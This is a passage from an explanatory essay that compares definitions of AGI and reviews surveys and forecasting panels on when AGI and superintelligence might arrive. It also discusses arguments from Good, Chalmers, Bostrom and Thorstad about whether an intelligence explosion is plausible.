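| Auditory processing | Recognising speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in about two years, but both models scored zero on long-term memory because neither could store new information from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall while still scoring zero on long-term memory, and that it would then be like a person with amnesia. They compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, and on that view the lowest score matters more than the total.

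Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weighting is a choice. Their treatment of workarounds is a choice too. A model can seem to remember if its developers feed it a long record of past conversations or give it a search tool, but Hendrycks and colleagues count this as masking a weakness. One could object that users care whether a system remembers, not where it keeps the memory, and that people rely on diaries too. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that long records take a lot of computation to process and don't work for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience. The ARC-AGI-3 results are only indirect evidence on this point, since they show that preserving a model's reasoning can make a huge difference within a single game but don't measure its memory over weeks.

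The threshold may also be higher than it sounds. A score of 100% requires mastery of every domain tested, whereas many well-educated adults are poor at calculus or can't keep a rhythm. But the definition excludes physical skills and specialised professional knowledge.

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. The website for *A Definition of AGI* lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for Astra or any other 2026 model. GPT-5's score of 57% is often useful as a record of where that model was weak, but it is weak evidence of whether the best systems of late 2026 would pass.

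### The case that human-level intelligence is already here

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist, appeared in *Nature* seven months before Astra's release. It concluded that "by reasonable standards" there are now artificial systems that are generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

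Chen and colleagues start from how people judge one another. People infer a friend's or colleague's general intelligence from what that person can do, without a definitive test, and become more confident as the evidence becomes more demanding. Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific work. They argue that leading language models have reached the first two tiers, and that requiring the third of a machine would be unfair because very few humans reach it. They also argue that many features of human thought aren't necessary for general intelligence, and that a system can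 have it without surpassing people.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can take on an open-ended range of other tasks. To predict the next word of a text well, a model has to learn a lot about the world the text describes. In people, language is more separate from other abilities, and someone who loses it through brain damage may still be able to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas says that language models don't separate language from reasoning as cleanly.

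*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to Chen and colleagues, objects that they treat "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. The difference matters because a system may be flexible enough to be called "generally intelligent" in the ordinary sense and still fail most of the proposed thresholds for AGI. The blog's larger objection is to the question itself.

Some researchers apply a much stricter standard. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities, and was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such gaps would disprove AGI only under a definition that allows no exceptions. Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, though it did them faster, and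 that it lacked a creative spark. His first point is a better argument against superintelligence than against AGI, since an AGI only has to equal people.

The weakest step in Chen and colleagues' argument is the comparison with how people judge one another. When a student wins a gold medal in mathematics, an employer can safely assume that the student also remembers last week and can tell when a task is finished, because humans who have one of these abilities nearly always have the others. An AI system can have one without the others. GPT-5 scored ten out of ten for mathematics and zero for long-term memory, a combination almost unknown in people. A medal is therefore weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person, and the natural way to test the machine's other abilities is to give it whole jobs.

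### Whole jobs

In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete, and measured how often the agent's result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort. GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted Huang's announcement, scored about 21%.

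The score has increased more than sixteenfold, so the first score was poor evidence in 2025 that AI was nowhere near human-level work. Parity with professionals could also mean a score of about 50% rather than 100%, because two equally good freelancers would each win about half the time if a judge had to pick the better result on every project. On that reasoning, 41.3% is not far from parity.

But the percentage doesn't measure how bad the failures are. A freelancer who narrowly loses 59 projects out of 100 would get the same score as one who does 41 superbly and delivers 59 that the client can't use. A client could safely hire only the first without checking everything. So the index is good evidence of rapid progress but weaker evidence about whether an AI could replace a professional outright.

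Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). Staff graded the output by hand against the standard they would expect of a colleague, and no model met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model released in September, averaged 65%. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor would at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and fail to recognise which findings mattered most. They also rated their own work above better work by humans.

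Epoch's sample is narrow because it covers the work of one organisation with specialist employees. A model that fell short of them could still match the median office worker. The comparison between the two leading models is more widely relevant. They roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results but were 17 points apart on the organisation's real work, so the benchmarks evidently don't measure something that matters for doing a job.

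### Why the same system can be brilliant and unreliable

Training data and feedback are part of the explanation. AI developers have enormous amounts of text to train on, and in mathematics and programming a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so a model can practise millions of times with accurate feedback. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5 was strongest in knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which all draw on abundant data. Developers have far less data on how a particular office makes decisions, and they have no automatic way to check whether a report emphasises the right finding.

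Benchmark questions also come with some of the work already done, because they supply the relevant information and have a definite answer. An employee often has to find out what the client wants, notice that a figure in last month's file is wrong, and decide when the work is good enough to send. After six months, an employee also knows which colleague to ask and which mistakes to avoid, but a model without lasting memory needs someone to supply that background again for each task.

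Long jobs also magnify small weaknesses. Suppose a project has 50 steps, a system gets each one right 97% of the time, and a single uncorrected error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing successfully is

$$0.97^{50} \approx 0.22,$$

or about 22%, though the system would score 97% on a test of the separate steps. Raising its reliability to 99% per step brings the chance up to about 61%. A modest improvement on a benchmark can therefore produce a large jump in completed projects, which may help to explain how scores on the Remote Labor Index rose so fast. Real workers catch many of their own errors, and so do AI agents, but a model that prefers its own output to better work is likely to miss some.

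So a system can be far better than human experts in one field and worse than an ordinary employee in another. By the time it reaches human level in its weakest field, it may be far better than people at nearly everything else.

Whether AGI is still theoretical therefore depends on the definition. The verdicts below apply to the best publicly available systems in December 2026, unless the table names a particular model. "Partly met" means the systems meet the standard on some relevant tasks, or the only test so far covers a small part of the standard.

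| Definition or test | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended ability through language (Agüera y Arcas) | Met | Language models handle a wide range of tasks that nobody trained them for individually |
| Conversation and expert-level problem solving (Chen and colleagues) | Met | Olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving |
| At least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks (level 2 of the 2023 DeepMind grid) | Partly met | Very strong exam results, but at least as good as professionals on only 41.3% of freelance projects |
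| Learning any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Partly met | Astra beat the typical player's efficiency at ARC-AGI-3, which covers only simple games |
| A well-educated adult's abilities in ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not met by GPT-5 | 57%, with nothing for long-term memory storage; the project's website gives no score for a later model |
| Eight of ten demanding tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | Not met | Marcus reportedly credits Astra with one or two; the bet runs to the end of 2027 |
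| Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Not met | The best system fell short of professionals on most freelance projects and of Epoch's staff standard on every task |
| "Generally smarter than humans" (OpenAI) | Untested | The phrase specifies neither the humans nor the tasks |
| Making coffee in a stranger's home | Untested for Astra | Astra would need a robot |

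## Surveys and forecasting panels: when, and how long after

Forecasters have to choose a threshold before they can say when a system will pass it, and they sometimes give very different dates for similar thresholds. In October 2023, AI researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two events that sound almost identical.

### Tasks and occupations

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. They asked some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others about the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The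 combined answers gave that a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

Since occupations consist of tasks, the two events should come at about the same time. If a machine can do everything a surgeon does, better and for less money, it has nothing left to learn about surgery. Slow adoption can't explain the difference, because both questions were about what machines could feasibly do, whether or not anyone used them.

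The choice of respondents can't explain it either. AI Impacts, the research project that runs the survey, wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could contact who had published in six leading venues. Of these, 15% took part, according to the project's *FAQ* on its methods. AI Impacts put most questions to a random subset of the respondents, and its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 774 people answered the one about full automation. The people who answered one question should therefore resemble those who answered the other, which makes the comparison a kind of experiment on wording.

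The dates combine many people's forecasts. Some respondents named the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, while others gave its chance of existing within three fixed numbers of years, a format that tends to produce later dates. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average crossed 50%.

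They say they don't know what caused the 69-year difference. If the two phrases refer to the same event, it is a framing effect, meaning that answers changed with wording that shouldn't matter. But the questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace particular workers, such as truck drivers, surgeons and AI researchers. The assumption about science could account for the 69 years only if respondents thought a long interruption of science was quite likely. The questions about particular workers are a more plausible cause, since thinking about a specific job brings to mind difficulties that are easy to overlook when reading "every task".

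The same split appeared in the first survey of the series, in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted, gave even odds of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122. By 2022, the dates for even odds were 2060 and 2164. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the date for HLMI was 13 years earlier and the date for full automation 48 years earlier, so the previous forecasts were probably not very firm.

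*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019 that used a much lower threshold. The survey defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that could collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2060, almost the same date as the 2016 survey's 2061 for every task. Researchers seem to have responded more to the general impression a question gave than to its exact terms, since they gave nearly the same date for these two very different thresholds and very different dates for two others that should be nearly equivalent.

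One way to handle the inconsistency is to give a range of years instead of a single one. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the 2023 survey's answers on tasks and occupations, and suggests saying that experts see a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The more familiar summary of the same survey, even odds by 2047, makes the change seem far more likely to come soon.

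AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose full title describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". By then the answers were nearly two years old, and at least one already looked badly wrong. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI released an AI-produced proof for one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026.

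### Checkable conditions: the Metaculus questions

Metaculus tries to avoid such ambiguity by listing checkable conditions. Its weak and strong AGI questions each require a single system to meet four such conditions.

| Kind of ability | Weak AGI | Strong AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a typed Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine |
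| Knowledge and reasoning | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, short sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to | Average 90% on a broad set of exam questions, with at least 75% in every subject |
| Technical skill | Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
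| Acting in an environment | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, using a robot body |
| **Median date, late October 2025** | **Autumn 2027** | **June 2033** |

The forecast date for the strong version is nearly six years later. Language models do best on exam questions and short programming problems, so most of the gap probably comes from the requirements to assemble a model car and satisfy hostile judges.

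A practical problem with the weak conditions is that somebody has to run the tests. The last Loebner Prize contest took place in 2019, and AI companies have little reason to limit a model to ten practice exams or a few days of a 1984 video game. A system could therefore have all the listed abilities for some time before anyone demonstrated them. Any such delay would shorten the measured time from weak AGI to superintelligence, because the measurement would start late.

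### A panel's opinion of AGI: LEAP

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the LEAP panel, which includes AI experts, economists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The institute asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, rather than relying on a list of tests. Its definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation and compares AI with workers as they performed in 2025.

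The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

These dates assume that AGI will arrive, so they are earlier than unconditional dates would be. If there is an 80% chance of AGI this century, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, around 2057 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. This is a rough figure, since the two medians may come from different people.

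The article also describes the milestone in two ways. Its formal definition requires AI to beat the 90th percentile of professionals, but a footnote describes the milestone as outperforming "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. The footnote's standard is higher, because one professional in ten is at or above the 90th percentile. A forecaster who had the footnote's version in mind would reasonably give a later date.

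Some of the panel's answers are hard to reconcile. By the calculation above, experts gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. But on average they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's effect on society would at least match that of agriculture, which the institute calls a "technology of the millennium". A few high answers can pull an average above the median, which may explain part of the difference. Otherwise, many panelists must expect AI to transform society before it meets the AGI definition, which is possible because an AI that failed at a few professions could still transform the others.

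Another example is METR's time horizon, the length of software task an AI can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. In April 2026 the best model's horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, a doubling about every seven months. At that pace the horizon would reach eight hours around September 2027, but the median forecast for eight hours was 2030 among the experts and 2028 among the superforecasters. Unless the experts had reason to expect a sharp slowdown, they were probably extending the recent trend for the near date and being cautious about the distant one. METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

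LEAP's method can also mislead readers. In an earlier wave, the institute described three scenarios for 2030 and asked experts what share of the panel would later say that reality most resembled each one. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism from a writer called titotal. An expert could have answered 23% while certain that progress would fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 77% of the panel would choose moderate and 23% rapid.

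The choice of scenarios may also have influenced panelists' answers. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* quotes part of the slow scenario, in which household robots in some homes can make coffee and unload a dishwasher by the end of 2030. Panelists who expected less progress had no slower scenario to choose.

### How long from human level to superintelligence?

Far fewer surveys ask how soon superintelligence would follow. In the best known, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom questioned four groups in 2012 and 2013. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a system that could do most jobs at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts later used the same term for a much more demanding standard. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, as Müller and Bostrom defined it, by 2040.

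Müller and Bostrom then asked people to assume that such a system existed and to estimate how likely it was that machine intelligence would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years, and within 30 years. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows what the 30-year answer would be if the chance given for the first two years stayed the same in every later two-year period.

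| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | 30-year chance at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% | 79% |
| Conferences on AGI | 15% | 90% | 91% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 5% | 55% | 54% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 5% | 50% | 54% |
| **All respondents** | **10%** | **75%** | **79%** |

For all respondents, the chance of no superintelligence in 15 successive two-year periods is

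$$0.9^{15} \approx 0.21,$$

which leaves a 79% chance that it arrives within 30 years. Three of the four groups gave answers within a few points of this pattern. At a constant rate, the AGI conference-goers' answers imply a gap with a median of about nine years. For the most cited authors, it is 30 years.

An intelligence explosion would not produce a constant rate. Someone who believes that human-level AI would quickly improve itself should put most of the probability in the first few years, and should become more doubtful if nothing has happened by then. Most respondents instead seem to have imagined superintelligence as a further breakthrough that might come at any time. But the mean answer for two years was 19%, almost twice the median, so some respondents thought a fast takeoff much more likely than the rest did.

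Müller and Bostrom write in their abstract that experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after human-level AI. This fairly describes the AGI conference attendees, who gave it a 90% chance, but the most cited authors gave it 50%.

The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked a similar question with higher thresholds at both ends. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks within two years of HLMI. This matches Müller and Bostrom's overall median, although the two surveys describe different gaps. Respondents may have chosen 10% more as a round number for "unlikely" than as an estimate. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median chance of machines vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI was 60%.

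AI Impacts also asks its respondents how likely an argument for an intelligence explosion is to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. In 2023, slightly more than half of respondents chose "about even chance" or higher.

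That seems to conflict with the low chances people gave for a takeoff within two years. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for instance tenfold, within two years of HLMI. But if the chance stays constant, 20% in two years becomes

$$1 - 0.8^{2.5} \approx 0.43,$$

or 43%, in five, and "about even chance" covered answers from 41% to 60%. So the answers may fit together after all. Many researchers apparently think that a feedback loop could transform technology within several years but that two years is too short.

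Metaculus users expect a much shorter gap. In late October 2025, their median for the time from weak AGI to a superintelligent oracle, a system that answers questions but doesn't act on its own, was 22.4 months. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks about superintelligent AI of any kind, and its median was about ten months longer. The users therefore put the chance of an oracle within two years slightly above 50%, compared with the researchers' 10% for superintelligence. Weak AGI is an easier milestone than HLMI and should be followed by a longer gap, so different definitions of AGI can't explain the shorter forecast. The users seem to expect faster progress, though an oracle may be easier to build than a system that surpasses people in whole professions. The range for the oracle was also very wide, from 5 months to 159, or more than 13 years.

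### Who answers

Who is surveyed may affect forecasts of the gap even more than forecasts of the date. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most cited authors gave human-level AI a 50% chance by 2050, and the AGI conference-goers gave it the same chance by 2040. They differed more on superintelligence, which the most cited authors gave a 50% chance within 30 years of human-level AI and the conference-goers 90%. The conference-goers made up 72 of the 170 respondents, and 65% of those invited replied, compared with 29% of the most cited authors and 10% of the Greek association's members. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises the sample's makeup, noting that only 29 of the 170 were leading AI experts and that most AI research at the time was not about general intelligence.

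AI Impacts took more care to avoid this. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and it paid people to respond. In 2023 it also compared those who answered with those who didn't. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI earlier, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. Only about 10% of respondents said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs, so AI safety researchers probably didn't dominate the sample. It also means that most respondents answered questions about superintelligence without having studied the subject closely.

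Forecasters who choose to take part in AI prediction exercises give much earlier dates. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast in a 2025 survey of participants was 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task.

| Who answered | When | Threshold | Median date or even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | Late October 2025 | Weak AGI: four tests, no robot | Autumn 2027 |
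| Participants in the survey reported by the AI Futures Project | 2025 | Better than humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus users | Late October 2025 | Strong AGI: four tests, including a robot | June 2033 |
| Müller and Bostrom's four groups | 2012–13 | Most professions as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Better than the 90th percentile of professionals on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 2047, if before 2100 |
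| Grace and colleagues' researchers | 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | As for LEAP superforecasters | 2050, if before 2100 |
| *Forecasting AI Progress* researchers | 2019 | More than 90% of economic tasks, better than the median worker | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues' researchers | 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |

Definitions don't explain the order of the dates in the table. Participants in the 2025 survey gave a date 20 years earlier than LEAP's experts did, even though they were forecasting AI that beats people at every cognitive task, which sounds harder than LEAP's 90% of tasks. LEAP's cost limit and its requirement that the panel agree might add a few years, but most of the difference must come from what the two groups believe about AI.

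People inside AI companies expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff think AI could do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

Such figures could reflect either better information or wishful thinking. Anthropic's staff know the newest models, and they already get more out of AI. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff say it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults. But the staff also chose to join a company that is trying to build very capable AI, and they benefit if it succeeds. Answers to the question about people's own work also differ partly because their jobs differ, since writing code is easier to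 automate than nursing.

Researchers are similarly divided. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025, and finds that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Seventeen of the 25 expected that companies or governments would increasingly reserve their most advanced coding and research systems for internal use. If they are right, outside experts who answer surveys will know less and less about the best systems.

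### How past forecasts have turned out

Old polls give reasons to distrust both optimistic and cautious forecasts. Müller and Bostrom describe a poll from the early 1970s in which 17% of the British and American computer scientists questioned wrongly expected machines with adult human intelligence in about 20 years. In 2006, at a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 100 of 123 people said that simulating every aspect of human intelligence would take more than 50 years or never happen. That forecast runs until 2056, but it looks much less likely to be right than it did in 2006.

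Müller and Bostrom also remark that predictions tend to cluster "around 'in 25 years or so'", no matter when people are asked. Grace and colleagues' HLMI date in 2023 and the LEAP experts' AGI date in 2026 were each 24 years away. The pattern isn't universal, since the 2016 survey's date was 45 years away. But 25 years is a comfortable forecast to give, because it is near enough to be taken seriously and too far away to embarrass the forecaster soon.

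Shorter-term forecasts are more useful because people can check them. In October 2026, Todd compared the forecasts of several groups with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

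Todd was a LEAP panelist and included his own mistakes. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists did. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July.

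These misses are correlated. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says he was unsure whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one. Anyone who made that error would have underestimated progress on many benchmarks. The scores are therefore strong evidence that forecasters underestimated one acceleration, but weaker evidence that they always underestimate AI.

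Some forecasts have instead predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, predicted superintelligence by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%, which means a year's predicted progress takes 16 months. The scenario was still more accurate than most of the panels' forecasts. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

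Participants in the 2025 survey, whose median forecast for human-level AI was 2030, were about right on benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue and overestimated public attention to AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the survey, which the organisers designed partly to test the view that automated AI research will lead to a surge in capabilities. One year of accurate benchmark forecasts supports these forecasters' judgement of current trends. It is less informative about 2030, because two people who agree on next year's scores can still disagree about whether AI will soon speed up its own development.

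Among LEAP's experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century", like electricity, by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters, who had been the most cautious of the specialists, moved further than the experts.

Nobody has a track record of forecasting the gap, because forecasts of it can't be scored until both milestones have passed. Sarma and colleagues note that the same is true of AGI, where even experts who know the systems well have no history of right and wrong answers by which to judge their confidence. The older answers about the gap deserve particular caution. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave theirs about a decade before ChatGPT, when only 40% of them thought artificial neural networks, the basis of every leading model today, would be among the main contributors to human-level AI.

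In Todd's comparison, most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI systems would improve but correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now. That is a reason to expect AGI earlier than the panels' medians if AGI is defined by ability, but not if the definition requires large effects on the economy.

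## Arguments for and against a rapid step to superintelligence

Surveys record how long people expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to take, but rarely their reasons. The best-known reason for expecting a short gap comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1959), who wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow.

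### Machines that design better machines

Good gave a fuller version in 1965, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes at the start of a long analysis. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
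4. People designed the first such machine, so it can design one better than itself. Its successor can do the same, and so on.

Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, which makes it a superintelligence on the 2023 DeepMind grid. The argument gives no reason to think that a machine equal to a median adult, or even to a good engineer, would quickly become much more capable.

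It also leaves open how large each improvement is and how long it takes. Suppose every machine designs a successor 10% better than itself. A hundredfold improvement then takes 49 generations, which is less than a year if each generation takes a week, but 49 years if each one needs a new chip and a year of training. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this generation time as the key quantity, and concludes that faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once developers could no longer shorten it.

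Chalmers fills in the part that Good left out. He calls a system at least as intelligent as an average human "AI", one more intelligent than the most intelligent human "AI+", and one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse "AI++". His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

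Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters". Defeaters are disasters, lack of interest, deliberate prevention or anything else that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems.

Chalmers's argument for the step from AI to AI+ relies on extendible methods, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend the method to produce geniuses. Machine learning looks extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. All of today's leading systems come from machine learning, so the premise that AI will come from an extendible method is easier to accept now than it was in 2010. Extending such a method may still be slow or expensive if each new model costs ten times as much as the last.

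Chalmers uses "soon after" loosely, to mean "within decades", although he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. Under the "decades" definition, someone could accept every premise of his argument and still expect a gap of forty years. His case for a shorter gap also assumes that AI+ would run on much faster hardware than the human brain.

He separates this idea of speed from intelligence. In a 1996 article that he quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined AIs that need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers. After the first doubling, the AIs think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physics would stop the process well before that, but machines could still become enormously faster this way without becoming any more intelligent.

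Chalmers also restates the argument without the word "intelligence", for readers who doubt that it names a single thing. This version requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that improves with the first. It fits current AI better, since existing systems have uneven abilities. It also shows another way the argument could fail, which is that AI might become far better at writing AI software while improving only slowly at medicine or diplomacy. That would not be superintelligence on any of the usual definitions.

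### Does each improvement make the next one easier?

The step from AI+ to AI++ requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considers that the thesis might fail because of diminishing returns. If a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the process never stops but the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

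His evidence that this won't happen is brief. He says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one observation from the beginning of a field, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than him and still unable to design a computer. Thorstad is right that the example can't support a claim about a hundred generations of machines.

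Nick Bostrom's 2014 book treats the question more generally. The speed at which a system's intelligence I grows depends on optimisation power O, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving it, and on recalcitrance R, the effort needed for each unit of improvement:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, O rises with I, and how fast intelligence grows then depends on R. The table assumes that O equals I, which starts at 1 and at first grows by one unit a year.

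| Recalcitrance as the system improves | Kind of growth | Time to become 10 times as intelligent | Time to become 1,000 times as intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion (R = 1/I) | Hyperbolic, reaching infinity after one year | 11 months | Just under a year |
| Stays constant (R = 1) | Exponential | 2.3 years | 6.9 years |
| Rises in proportion (R = I) | Linear | 9 years | 999 years |

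Bostrom's model of an intelligence explosion assumes falling recalcitrance, meaning that each unit of improvement takes less effort than the last. According to Thorstad, the first doubling of intelligence in this model takes seven and a half months, a thousandfold increase takes just under 18 months, and intelligence goes to infinity at 18 months. Bostrom defends the assumption with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If AI systems doubled in capacity every 18 months while developers put in roughly constant effort, then the effort needed for each unit of improvement must have been falling.

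Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant. Economists estimate that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. But that is about four doublings of effort, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period. If intelligence were proportional to transistors, recalcitrance would still have fallen steeply enough for an intelligence explosion.

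So Thorstad's objection depends on his other point, that intelligence is not proportional to hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration that found exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance.

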